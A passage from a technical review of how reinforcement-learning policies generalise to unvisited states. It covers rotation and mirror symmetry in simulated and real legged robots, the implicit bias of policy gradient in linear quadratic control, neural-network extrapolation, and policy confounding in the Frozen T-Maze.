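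Chen and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged cheetah, always starting it at a heading of about 0 degrees, and then tested it at other headings. The table gives the average returns over three training runs.

| Heading at the start | SWAT, 500,000 steps | SET, 500,000 steps | SWAT, 1 million steps | SET, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, as in training | 1,886 | 1,587 | 2,593 | 4,622 |
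| 90° | 1,006 | 1,696 | 1,340 | 4,800 |
| 180° | 121 | 1,660 | −6 | 4,756 |
| 270° | 791 | 1,388 | 1,194 | 4,900 |
| Random | 1,232 | 1,465 | 1,179 | 4,903 |

The cheetah gets no reward for staying upright, so a return near zero means it made almost no progress. The second half of SWAT's training raised the return by about 700 points at the familiar heading but not at all at the opposite one.

Chen and colleagues do not state whether the destination turned with the robot in this test. SET lost no points at 180 degrees, which suggests that the destination did turn, or at least lay in a familiar direction relative to the robot. If only the robot had turned, the destination would have been behind it, and SET should have lost points, if only for the time it takes to turn round. Equivariance does not guarantee good returns in that situation, because no rotation converts it into one with the destination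 in front.

On this reading, SWAT's collapse is a true violation of symmetry. Because the task is symmetric, the gap between SWAT's two scores after a million steps means it scored at least 2,598 points below the optimum at 180 degrees. The figures for 90 and 270 degrees are less certain because the three training runs differed widely there. At 90 degrees, the standard error is 668 points, half the average score.

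### The cheaper route to the same result

Heading normalisation can also keep returns level at every heading, without an equivariant network. It converts the positions, velocities and target direction into a frame that turns with the robot before passing them to the network. The policy still receives the target's direction relative to the robot's front, but not the compass direction. It therefore doesn't have to learn the invariance, just as it doesn't when the x coordinate is missing. Chen and colleagues did not include normalised policies in the test with a fixed training heading, but such a policy receives the same numbers at every heading when the target turns too, so its performance cannot depend on the heading.

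They did compare the methods after ordinary training with random headings, using SWAT and a plain fully connected network, both with normalisation. They then repeated the test with the definition of "forward" shifted by 180 degrees.

| Policy | Humanoid | Humanoid, front shifted | Cheetah | Cheetah, front shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, normalised | 13,142 | 58 | 11,357 | −3 |
| SWAT, normalised | 8,518 | 92 | 15,925 | −1 |
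| SET | 9,932 | 10,106 | 14,988 | 14,958 |

SET has no clear advantage when the front is defined as in training, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it only performs about as well as normalised SWAT. The plain network had the highest average on the humanoid, though its runs varied widely.

The shifted columns change only the convention for describing the robot and its surroundings, so the failures there show how little symmetry the networks had learned, not how they behave in new states. A normalised network given numbers for a robot that faces backwards does no better than SWAT did at 180 degrees, so all its protection comes from converting the inputs. That conversion is enough for a single robot with an agreed front, but it is less satisfactory when one policy has to control many bodies. In that setting, SET scored higher than normalised SWAT on all six bodies that were absent from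 training, although on the two cheetahs the difference was small compared with the spread between runs.

A designer can also impose too much symmetry. Chen and colleagues tested a version of SET that treats every rotation in space alike, including those that tip the robot over, and has no usable information about which way is down. It did nearly as well as SET on the cheetah, which is hard to knock over, but much worse on the humanoid, because it imposes a symmetry that gravity rules out.

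### Goals in every direction

Rotated experience can also come from a robot that has learned to walk in only one direction. *Goal-Conditioned Batch Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Invariant Locomotion* (Mavalankar, 2020) tried this with the Ant, the Minitaur (a small four-legged robot) and a humanoid. Mavalankar first used a standard algorithm to train each robot to walk in a single direction, and kept the state, the action and the position reached at each step. A second policy then learned, through supervised learning, to produce the recorded action from the state and the position reached, which served as the goal.

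Mavalankar added other directions by turning the robot's starting pose by a random angle, replaying the same actions in the simulator and recording what happened. This relies on the physics being the same in every direction on a flat floor. In another variant, the network first encodes the state and goal as a list of numbers, and training penalises differences between the encodings of an original step and its rotated copy.

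The table gives each robot's closest distance to its goal, averaged over 100 runs on 10 random seeds. Smaller numbers are better.

| Training | Humanoid | Minitaur | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with goals | 2.160 | 1.358 | 2.608 |
| Supervised, data from one direction | 2.777 | 1.403 | 2.155 |
| Supervised, with rotated copies | 1.936 | 1.212 | 1.721 |
| Supervised, with rotated copies and matched encodings | 1.779 | 0.904 | 1.105 |

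Hindsight Experience Replay learns from failed attempts by treating the place the robot reached as if it had been the goal. It did not close the gap, doing slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the Ant and worse on the other two robots.

A goal that rotates with the robot makes the task symmetric, so part of the improvement from the rotated copies came from correcting a true violation of symmetry. It is hard to tell how large a part, because adding a copy of every run doubles the data, which might have helped by itself. The averages also combine goals straight ahead with goals that the robot has to turn towards, and a robot facing away from its goal is not a rotated copy of one that faces it.

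Comparing the last two rows avoids the first of these problems, because both policies learned from the same doubled data. Matching the encodings cut the Ant's distance by another 36 percent. Even after training on its experience from other angles, the ordinary network had not fully learned that both versions of a state require the same action. Individual runs varied a lot, however, with standard deviations of nearly 1 on the Ant in both cases.

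### When rotation is free and turning still fails

A robot's control policy can be fully symmetric under rotation and still be unable to turn a corner. Böhm, Chapman and Pounds (2025), in *Training Directional Locomotion for Quadrupedal Low-Cost Robotic Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cheap four-legged robot directly on real hardware. Its policy receives the angle between the robot's actual and required headings, its roll, its servo positions and the distance it has covered in the required direction. It never receives a compass direction, so these inputs stay the same if the robot and its required heading both turn by 90 degrees.

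The researchers compared three ways to choose the required heading at the start of each training episode. They used the robot's current heading, that heading plus a random angle of up to 45 degrees to either side, or that heading plus a random angle from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. With the normal distribution, about one episode in three began with the robot more than 45 degrees off the required heading. Training with each method lasted 600 episodes of 500 steps. The researchers then tested the best policy from each method on three courses, where an external controller updated the required heading every five seconds.

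All three policies walked in a straight line. On a rough circle, which needs only small turns in one direction, the policy that had always started on course overshot, ended up far off its required heading and needed help several times. The policy trained with errors of up to 45 degrees completed the circle with small nudges. The policy trained with the normal distribution was the only one to complete the circle unaided and the only one to complete a figure of eight.

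According to the abstract, the robot trained in any other way could walk straight ahead but failed tests that involved turns. That fits the policy that always started on course, but it slightly understates the ability of the one trained with errors of up to 45 degrees. That policy covered the most ground in the straight-line test and handled turns well up to the edge of its training range. Slightly beyond 45 degrees, the robot stopped and its motor commands no longer changed.

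These failures do not violate rotation symmetry, because an error of 60 degrees is not a rotated copy of an error of 20 degrees. It is a different problem with a different solution, and two of the three training methods rarely or never included it. The comparison uses only one selected policy per method and one robot, but the failure begins almost exactly at the limit of the training range, so it is hard to attribute to anything other than that limit.

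Böhm and colleagues also mention a danger in repositioning a robot by hand between episodes. If people tend to put it down angled to the same side, it may learn to turn in only one direction. A 30-degree error to the left is the mirror image of a 30-degree error to the right, so this failure would violate a different symmetry, mirror symmetry.

### Left and right

Leaving numbers out of the policy's input does not work for mirror symmetry. A robot that leans left must push differently from one that leans right, so the policy has to receive the direction of the lean. In the mirrored state, the policy receives different numbers and has to swap its left and right commands.

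Learned gaits often look lopsided. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) complained in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* that simulated characters trained by deep reinforcement learning looked nothing like real runners. They added a term to the training objective that encourages symmetric actions, and gave the characters physical assistance that they gradually withdrew. This produced more even gaits in characters with two, four and six legs. An odd-looking gait may still be as fast as an even one, in which case the asymmetry is harmless.

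Sometimes the simulated body is lopsided. Researchers who measure gait asymmetry on versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d are testing an asymmetric task, because the left foot has a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. The Farama Foundation set both to 1.9 in version 5. A policy that used its two legs differently in the older versions was adapting to a real difference, and swapping the legs' roles would have been a mistake.

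Better evidence comes from *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 27 motorised joints, to follow commands for forward, sideways and turning speed. The policy receives joint readings, rotation speeds, the commands, a clock signal and the direction of gravity relative to the body. None of these inputs depends on the robot's position or compass heading, so the policy automatically respects translation and rotation symmetry, but it can still break mirror symmetry.

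The baseline is DreamWaQ, a PPO-based method for legged robots. A second version adds a penalty for asymmetric actions. SE-Policy uses an equivariant network for the policy and an invariant one for the critic, which estimates returns during training. A fourth version has the equivariant policy but an ordinary critic.

Nie and colleagues measure asymmetry in two ways. The spatial measure is the equivariance error under mirroring. The temporal measure compares each joint's action with the action of the matching joint on the other side half a stride later. Both are in radians because the actions are target joint angles.

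| | DreamWaQ | With penalty | Equivariant policy, ordinary critic | SE-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariance error (radians) | 0.308 | 0.082 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-stride difference (radians) | 0.225 | 0.166 | 0.092 | 0.079 |
| Velocity error (cm/s) | 16.4 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| Average step of each foot (metres) | 0.25 and 0.13 | 0.15 and 0.20 | 0.18 and 0.21 | 0.18 and 0.18 |

(For the version with the penalty, the paper's text gives a velocity error of 12.2 in one place and 13.9 in another. The results table has 13.9.)

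The baseline limps, with one foot stepping almost twice as far as the other. A limp alone does not show that a policy lacks equivariance, because the policy in the third column is exactly equivariant and its steps still differ by 3 centimetres. Equivariance requires the policy to take the mirrored action in a mirrored state, but it does not require the robot to reach that state half a stride later. The same equivariant policy can sustain a limp favouring either leg, and the robot's starting movements may determine which one occurs.

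Unlike the step lengths, the equivariance error of 0.308 is direct evidence that the baseline responds differently to mirrored situations, even though the task's rewards and robot design are symmetric. Training also varied masses, centres of mass and motor properties, so an individual simulated robot may not have been exactly symmetric, but the policy's observations do not include those variations.

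The violation also worsens tracking. After training with the same settings, the baseline's velocity error is two-thirds higher than SE-Policy's. But the penalty removed almost three-quarters of the equivariance error and achieved only 38 percent of the total improvement in tracking, so some of the benefit may come from other effects of the equivariant architecture on learning. Scores also vary widely within every version except the full SE-Policy, by 8 to 10 centimetres per second either side of the average.

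A test in eight directions shows the damage more clearly. Nie and colleagues commanded the simulated robot to walk outwards from the centre of a flat area along straight lines. SE-Policy stayed close to the lines, and its paths to the left and right were roughly mirror images. The baseline drifted increasingly far from the lines. With the penalty, the robot stayed closer than the baseline but tended to veer left. A harmless preference for one leg would not cause these deviations. Results were broadly similar when the real robot had to walk 10 metres within a marked lane. In one trial, SE-Policy stayed inside the boundary while the baseline stepped out.

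## The view that training leaves unvisited states undetermined

In the second half of training, the cheetah controlled by an ordinary transformer kept improving at its familiar heading but not at the opposite one. On one view this is unsurprising, because a policy's training score does not depend on its actions in states it never reaches. Many policies tie for the best score but act differently in unvisited states. Which one training produces depends on the learning algorithm, the network and its initial weights.

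### What the training score leaves open

A result called the performance difference lemma makes the point exact. Agarwal and colleagues, who credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002), state it for any two policies, here π and μ, and any start state s₀:

V^μ(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d^μ(s) Σₐ μ(a | s) [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)].

The visitation distribution d^μ describes runs of μ that start from s₀. The term in square brackets is the benefit of taking action a once and then following π. If μ acts as π does in every state that μ visits, these benefits average to zero in each of those states, and μ and π have equal returns. If a trained Ant never faces backwards in its benchmark, for example, replacing its actions in all backward-facing poses with random torques would not change its score.

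The same weighting appears in the gradient that policy gradient methods follow:

∇V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d^π(s) Σₐ Q^π(s, a) ∇π(a | s),

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters. A state with d^π(s) = 0 contributes nothing. Practical algorithms take liberties with this formula. Many of them, according to *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025), sample states from a distribution other than the discounted one that the theory requires. SAC and TD3 also replay stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. Such departures change how much each visited state counts, but they give no weight to a state that the agent has never visited.

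If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each state, the entries for unvisited states would keep their initial values. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update that improves the action in a visited state also changes the actions in unvisited ones. These changes are side effects, and they go uncorrected because the policy receives no rewards in unvisited states.

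Many theoretical guarantees also don't extend to unvisited states, because they contain a ratio of test to training probabilities. According to *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), this ratio is finite only if training covers every state that can occur in the test. Otherwise the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing, though this doesn't mean the policy will fail. To find out what the policy does in unvisited states, we need to know which of the tied solutions the algorithm tends to find, a tendency researchers call its implicit bias.

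### A control problem with a known answer

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study a problem simple enough for them to work this out. In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the state x is a list of D numbers and the controller (the control theorist's word for a policy) chooses a push u. The next state is

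xₕ₊₁ = Axₕ + Buₕ,

where the matrix A describes how the state moves by itself and B how the push affects it. The controller is a third matrix, K, and its push is u = Kx. Control theorists minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. The cost in this version is the sum of squared distances from the origin,

J(K) = ‖x₀‖² + ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_H‖²,

averaged over the training start states. H is the number of steps, or horizon.

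Training does not determine a unique controller when the objective does not penalize control inputs, the controller can push the state in any direction, and the training start states do not span the state space. An optimal controller brings each training start state x₀ to the origin in one step, which requires BKx₀ = −Ax₀. The objective for that start then equals ‖x₀‖², its first term, which no controller can reduce. With a five-dimensional state and one training start, K has 25 entries, but this requirement gives only five equations. The remaining 20 degrees of freedom can take any value without changing the training objective.

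Razin and colleagues measure extrapolation on start states perpendicular to all the training ones. Their optimality measure is the average squared distance from the origin after one step, ‖(A + BK)x₀‖², over a set of such states of length 1, so it reflects only the controller's first action. Their cost measure is the total cost minus the optimal cost, so it also reflects later steps. They divide each measure by its value for a reference controller that is optimal from the training starts and does nothing in the perpendicular directions. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

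Training starts from K = 0 and repeatedly subtracts a multiple of the exact gradient. Each row of that gradient is a weighted sum of states that the system passed through in the current round, so each row of K is a weighted sum of states visited during training. If x is perpendicular to all of those states, Kx = 0, and the controller does nothing in x, just as it did before training. This is the core of Razin and colleagues' Proposition 1.

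If A and B are both the identity matrix, the system never explores new directions during training. The state stays where it is unless pushed, and every push points along the directions of the starting states. The proposition shows that both ratios are then exactly 1, whatever starting states are used in training.

### A symmetric task with an asymmetric solution

Razin and colleagues' proposition has a direct consequence for symmetry, although symmetry is not their subject. A two-dimensional example shows this. Let A and B be the identity, so that the next state is x + u. Rotating the state x and the push u together rotates the next state and leaves its distance from the origin unchanged, so every rotation of the plane is a symmetry of the task. The ideal controller, K = −I, pushes any state straight back to the origin and is equivariant under every rotation.

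Now train from the single start state e₁ = (1, 0). The state never leaves the first axis, so K keeps the form diag(k, 0), and its training cost is the sum of (1 + k)^2h for h from 0 to H. The minimum is at k = −1. Training produces

K = diag(−1, 0),

which earns a perfect training score. Started from e₂ = (0, 1), a quarter-turn away, this controller does nothing. The state stays at distance 1 for the whole episode and the cost is H + 1, compared with an optimum of 1. The equivariance error there is 1, the full size of the push that the controller should have made. From a start at angle θ to the first axis the cost is 1 + H sin²θ. With a horizon of 20 it is 6 at 30 degrees and 21 at 90.

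Any K that sends e₁ to −e₁ has the same training cost, whatever it does to e₂, but these tied controllers perform very differently when started from e₂. One is the ideal controller, −I. Another doubles the second coordinate at every step and accumulates a cost of about 1.5 trillion over 20 steps. Training ends up between these extremes because K started at zero. If K had initially sent e₂ to some other multiple of e₂, training would have left that unchanged.

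A little experience in the second direction removes the tie, but the controller may still learn slowly. If half the episodes start from (1, 0.1) and half from (1, −0.1), about 6 degrees to either side of the axis, the ideal controller is the only optimum. But the gradient for the second direction is initially a hundredth as strong as for the first, and ignoring that direction adds only 0.2 to a best possible training cost of 1.01. Ignoring it adds 20 to the cost when an episode starts from e₂. The Ant's narrow range of start headings puts it in a similar position, although turning it is not a symmetry of its task.

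At 180 degrees the cost in the example falls back to 1, because any linear controller satisfies K(−x) = −Kx. The linear form guarantees this one symmetry, but a neural network may lack it. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, 2026) studies a small network that must bring a single number x to zero. The network's units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without constant terms, such a network acts as two separate controllers, with one gain (the ratio of push to position) for positive x and another for negative x.

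The gradient of the cost with respect to each gain is proportional to a discounted sum of the squared positions that the system visits on that gain's side of zero. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe assume start states on both sides and prove, under further conditions on the network's size and initial weights, that both gains very probably converge to the same optimal value. Their formula also suggests, though they do not claim this, that the negative side's gain gets no training if every start is positive and the controller never overshoots zero, because the sum for that side is then zero. Unless some units switch sides during training, the policy then keeps its initial gain at negative positions, even though they mirror the positive ones it has learned to control.

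### When the system explores by itself

Razin and colleagues' second proposition describes the opposite case. The matrix A now moves the state from e₁ to e₂, from e₂ to e₃ and so on, and from the last direction back to e₁. Training again uses only the start state e₁, but the initial controller does nothing, so the first episode tours all D directions. If H is a multiple of D and the learning rate is 1/(H²/D + H), a single update gives the best possible training cost. Both extrapolation ratios are then at most

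4(D − 1)² / (H + D)².

For D = 5, this bound is 0.64 at a horizon of H = 5 and 64/625, or about 0.10, at H = 20. It shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.

The remaining error comes from directions that the tour reaches later, because the update teaches the controller to cancel only part of their motion. The fraction canceled for direction e_d is 1 − 2(d − 1)/(H + D). For D = 5 and H = 20, the controller cancels all of the motion from e₁ and 92, 84, 76 and 68 percent of the motion from the other four, which gives an exact optimality ratio of 0.048, about half the bound. Pushes in later directions affect fewer of the remaining steps, so they count for less in the gradient. A longer episode reduces this imbalance. A cost that counts only the first coordinate also helps, because a push at any stage of the tour then affects the same number of steps with nonzero cost. Razin and colleagues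 prove that extrapolation, measured by this narrower cost, is perfect even with a finite horizon.

The finished controller sends e₁ to the origin in one step and never goes near the other directions. All its training data on them comes from the poorly controlled first episode. On this view, therefore, the coverage of the whole training history matters, and the finished policy's visitation distribution can badly understate it.

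The result also shows that policy gradient has a different implicit bias from gradient descent in supervised linear regression. When a linear regression is underdetermined, gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Razin and colleagues prove that the corresponding controller here does nothing in the perpendicular directions. Policy gradient finds a controller that has a larger sum and performs better.

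The problem can remain even when pushes are penalised, as large torques are in the Ant's reward. A penalty leaves a single optimal controller only if optimal behaviour itself covers the space. With an infinite horizon and pushes penalised as heavily as distance, the best controller for the touring system cancels about 62 percent of the motion at each step. The state still passes through every direction as it shrinks, so only one controller is optimal. When A and B are the identity, the best path from e₁ stays on the first axis, so infinitely many controllers remain tied.

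### Random systems and neural controllers

Most systems fall between these extremes. Razin and colleagues also consider a matrix A whose entries are drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√D. Without control, such a system almost surely explores every direction from any non-zero start. They prove that in this case a single update reduces the expected optimality measure to at most 1 − ηH(H − 1)/D times its expected value for the reference controller, where η is the learning rate.

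The guarantee is extremely weak. For D = 5 and H = 5, it requires a learning rate so small that the guaranteed improvement is at most one part in 65 billion. It covers only the first update and does not apply to the cost measure. In experiments with the same D and H, across 20 runs, controllers for the identity system did not extrapolate at all, as the theory requires. Controllers for touring and random systems extrapolated substantially but imperfectly. Extrapolation was often weaker for random systems than for touring ones, which the theory does not explain.

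The last experiments replace the linear controller with a ReLU network and the linear system with a simulated pendulum or quadcopter. The pendulum must swing up and balance, and the quadcopter, whose state has 12 numbers, must hover at a target point. An untrained network outputs almost nothing, so the pendulum and quadcopter fall at first, and training covers many states lower than the ones it started from. The trained networks brought the system close to its target from unseen start states at lower heights, with almost no excess control cost. For the quadcopter, Razin and colleagues also found some extrapolation to starts displaced sideways, though how well the network extrapolated varied with the distance from the training starts.

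They then trained deliberately bad controllers by adding a term to the objective that rewarded steering the system to the wrong place from unseen starts. These networks still did well from the training starts but failed from the others. This is direct evidence that the training objective also leaves behavior from unseen starts undetermined for neural networks in non-linear systems. However, the good controllers' near-zero ratios compare them with these deliberately bad ones, which are much easier to beat than the do-nothing controller used in the linear experiments.

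### How much of the state space training reaches

The identity system explores so little because it has no motion of its own. A walking robot has plenty, but its early episodes may still cover little of the state space. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that if a policy has dₐ action dimensions, the states it reaches from a given state lie close to a surface of at most 2dₐ + 1 dimensions, however many dimensions the state space has.

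Roughly, each of the dₐ action dimensions can push the state in one direction, and each contributes a second direction because the effect of a push changes as the state moves. The last dimension is the system's own drift. The theorem applies only to short stretches of time from one state, with deterministic physics and an extremely wide network with one hidden layer. Tiwari and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the exact bound, since their outline of the proof counts one more dimension when the elapsed time varies, but either way the bound grows with the number of action dimensions, not state dimensions. An earlier paper, *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2022), gives a tighter bound of dₐ + 1, but for the set of all reachable states.

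To test the bound, Tiwari and colleagues trained agents on four MuJoCo tasks and sampled states from their evaluation runs. They estimated the dimension by comparing each state's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are nearly equal in a set of many dimensions.

| Task | Action dimensions | Numbers in the observation | Bound, 2dₐ + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 6 | 17 | 13 |
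| Cheetah | 6 | 17 | 13 |
| Reacher | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 8 | 5 |

In all four tasks the estimate was below the bound and far below the number of values in the observation. The comparison with the observation overstates the reduction for Reacher, whose 11 values describe only six independent quantities: two joint angles, two joint speeds and the target's two coordinates. The samples also come from trained agents, so they do not show the range of states visited earlier in training.

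In a toy experiment, a controller pushes only the last variable in a chain of 3 to 10 variables. A suitable sequence of pushes can drive this system to any state, but the states that 1,000 randomly drawn network policies attained over short times had an estimated dimension of at most 3, even for the longest chain.

A 13-dimensional surface in a 17-dimensional space has no volume, so almost any small displacement in a random direction leaves it. The policy may still act sensibly just off the surface. Knowing that the surface has a low dimension also doesn't show where it lies. The states of a swimmer facing north and those of a swimmer facing east form sets of the same dimension, and the theorem does not establish whether training visits one or both. The surface also shifts as the policy improves. Tiwari et al. (2026), in *From Ticks to Flows*, derive an equation for how the distribution of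 states changes at each gradient step when the learning rate is vanishingly small, and support it with a toy control task.

### What a network does away from its data

Once a state lies outside the data, the network's structure and training determine the action. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this for supervised regression with ReLU networks in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They found that the output of such a network soon becomes linear along any straight line outwards from the origin, so a network that has learned a curve continues it as a straight line outside the data. They proved this for very wide networks with two layers. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the predictions outside the data.

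Networks of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated well only when the target was itself a tanh function. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverges on both sides of its data, although a single GELU unit, a smoothed version of ReLU, grows on one side and flattens on the other.

Xu and colleagues' findings about the shape of the training data are more relevant to a turned robot. Even a linear target needs training examples in every direction from the origin. For very wide networks, they prove that 2d well-chosen examples suffice in d dimensions, one in each basis direction and one opposite each. When all training examples had the same value in one input, or only negative values in some inputs, the networks' errors elsewhere were much larger. A robot that always starts at the same heading resembles the first case, and one that always corrects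 its course to the left resembles the second. The analogy is loose, because a policy learns from rewards and a robot's heading wobbles as it runs.

Unfamiliar inputs can also have the opposite effect. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets and found that the outputs usually drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was often close to the best single answer possible without using the input. They trace the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals and the network's constant terms dominate the output. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

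These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of input. Xu and colleagues study inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly study unfamiliar pictures whose pixel values are no larger than usual. A robot moving at ten times its normal speed is closer to Xu's case, and a robot facing backwards at normal speed is closer to Kang's. Neither group trained policies, so the comparison is only suggestive. The motor commands of Böhm and colleagues' quadruped stopped changing just beyond its training range, which could fit either finding. The policy's output may have become constant, or it may have kept growing after the motors reached their limit.

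Falling back on a constant output is cautious for a classifier. Kang and colleagues use this to train networks that tend to abstain on unfamiliar inputs, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A robot that is tipping over has no safe way to abstain. If its torques are constant, it has stopped responding to its own movements, which is how the controller that did nothing at e₂ failed.

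### How one bad action leads to the next

Comparing the optimality measure with the cost measure shows how a mistake builds up. If the state in the two-dimensional example is instead multiplied by a factor a at each step without control, training from e₁ gives K = diag(−a, 0). The controller then makes the same mistake of doing nothing at e₂ for every a, but the consequences over 20 steps vary greatly with a.

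| Factor per step | Squared distance after one step | Excess cost over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 255 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after one step, but after 20 steps the excess cost is 60 times as high in the last case as in the first. A pole or a humanoid standing upright resembles the last case, because gravity enlarges any lean that the policy fails to correct.

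The controller in this example is no worse far from the origin than near it, but a neural policy may be. Its first wrong action moves the robot away from the states in its training data and into states where the network is less reliable, and the next action moves the robot further away still. If a deviation grows by 10 percent at each step of 0.05 seconds, it is nearly seven times as large after one second. A policy that is only slightly wrong in the first unfamiliar state can therefore end up in a state for which its training did not prepare it, as the relay agents did when they tried to change the humanoid's posture in mid-run.

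Exploration during training counteracts this. In the touring system, any error the controller fails to cancel moves into the next direction, where the controller has also learned to push. An error that leads back to familiar states dies out.

### Undetermined need not mean wrong

A policy can still succeed in an unvisited state. Neural networks routinely do well on new data even though many other functions would fit their training data. The deliberately spoiled pendulum and quadcopter networks show that failure away from the training starts was possible, but ordinary training produced good controllers. A critic could object that this view is too accommodating because it fits any outcome in a new state, with success attributed to a favourable implicit bias and failure to an unfavourable one.

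Razin and colleagues answer part of this objection by predicting where the successes will occur. Their networks did well from lower starting heights, which the systems had reached by falling while still untrained. In the identity system, where training explored nothing new, the controllers did not extrapolate at all. Success by luck is also less likely in some tasks than in others. A tipping robot needs a push of about the right size in the right direction within a fraction of a second, and a network whose output continues in a straight line or settles on a constant has no particular tendency to produce one.

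If the training score does not depend on what an agent does in unvisited states, agents with equally good scores should differ widely there, as the SAC agents did in the humanoid relay. More training from the same start states should not help, and it did not help the cheetah at 180 degrees or the cooks in a rearranged kitchen. Agents should do better when trained from diverse start states, as they did in both the walking and the cooking experiments.

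The relay agents' gains from restarting in their own earlier states fit this view less well, because they suggest that some of the agents' failures were in states they had already visited. This could not happen in the linear problem, where no update changes what K does in a direction once that direction drops out of the visited states. But a neural network shares its parameters among all states, so later training can overwrite what it learned earlier. To explain the relay result, a defender of the view has to extend it to states that the agent visited earlier but no longer visits.

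Extended in this way, the view also applies to policies whose training favours neither side. The limping humanoid's body and rewards were the same for left and right, and no start state or command obviously kept it from reaching mirrored situations. But a robot that always takes its long step with the same foot rarely enters the mirror images of its own poses. Later training data therefore contains few of those poses, and the reward does little to train the policy to handle them as well as the originals.

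## The view that policies learn shortcuts from their own behaviour

The relay agents improved when they restarted in states from earlier in their own training, which suggests that a policy can lose an ability it once had. One proposed explanation is that a routine makes some inputs redundant. If an agent always does the same thing in the same place, the network can infer what happened earlier from the agent's location and stop using the inputs that first carried that information. The agent then keeps succeeding only while it stays on its usual path.

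In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) use the term policy confounding for cases where the policy creates a correlation between observations and outcomes that would disappear if the agent behaved differently. They use out-of-trajectory generalisation to mean the agent's ability to cope when it leaves its usual path within the same environment.

### A signal that the agent can forget

Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid. The agent receives a green or purple signal at the start cell and must then travel right to one of two goals at the far end. The goal of the matching colour gives a reward of 1, the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start. The policy network receives a stack of past observations, so it can still use the signal later.

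An agent that wanders about the maze needs to remember the signal until the end. A trained agent has a routine. It moves up from the start after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows a separate shortest path to each goal. From then on, whenever it is on the upper path, the signal was green, so its location tells it which goal to choose. (There are other shortest routes. The shortcut works only if the agent's two routes share no cells after the start.)

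Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in the ordinary maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle, which makes an agent slide from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that received a green signal can therefore end up on the purple path. If it relies on location alone, it walks to the purple goal and loses a point instead of gaining one. The return on the icy maze, averaged over ten training runs, rose early in training and then fell as the agents committed to fixed routes.

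The ice changes the transition probabilities, so this doesn't test only the effect of new states. But an agent in the ordinary maze could also reach the lower path after a green signal by taking another route, and the usual rules apply beyond the ice. The agent loses reward because it chooses the wrong goal after the slide.

To check that the agents ignored the signal, Suau and colleagues gave the network the same observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, swapping the signal barely changed them. After 10,000 steps, it changed them a great deal in the top right-hand cell, near the goals. This effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, by which time the effect at the start cell had grown. So the agents learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped, whereas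 the linear controllers that did nothing in unexplored directions had never learned to do anything there.

### Enough information for one routine

The theory concerns how much of the state a policy needs. A state representation Φ keeps some of the variables that describe the state and drops the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps still determine the reward and the probabilities of what comes next, for all states and actions:

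R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and Pr(Φ(s') | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s') | Φ(s), a).

In the maze, the initial signal and the current location together form a Markov representation, but location alone does not because the same goal cell can give a reward of 1 or −1.

A policy-Markov representation has to meet these conditions only in the states a particular policy visits and for the actions it takes there. For the trained maze agent, location alone is enough from the second step onwards.

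Proposition 1 of *Bad Habits* shows that for any policy and any Markov representation from which no variable can be removed, there is a policy-Markov representation that needs no variables beyond those in the Markov one in the states the policy visits. Sometimes it needs fewer, because the policy has fewer states to tell apart. In the extreme case, an agent that never leaves its start cell needs no variables at all, because its reward and next state are always the same.

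Another theorem shows that whenever a policy needs only some of the variables in this way, its representation is confounded. This means that what the policy experiences differs from what would happen if someone set the retained variables by hand and allowed every possible value of the others. For example, a trained agent that reaches the green goal itself always receives a reward of 1, but an agent that someone places there receives 1 or −1, depending on a signal that its location no longer reveals.

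A routine can also make irrelevant variables useful. In another example from the paper, an agent walks from a fixed start to a goal, avoids penalty cells and can read a clock. Once its route is fixed, it can work out its position from the time, so it could choose every move by the clock alone. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already studied backgrounds that change with an agent's progress and can become false cues. Suau and colleagues class the relay failures as the same kind of problem, with the robot's habitual posture as the cue.

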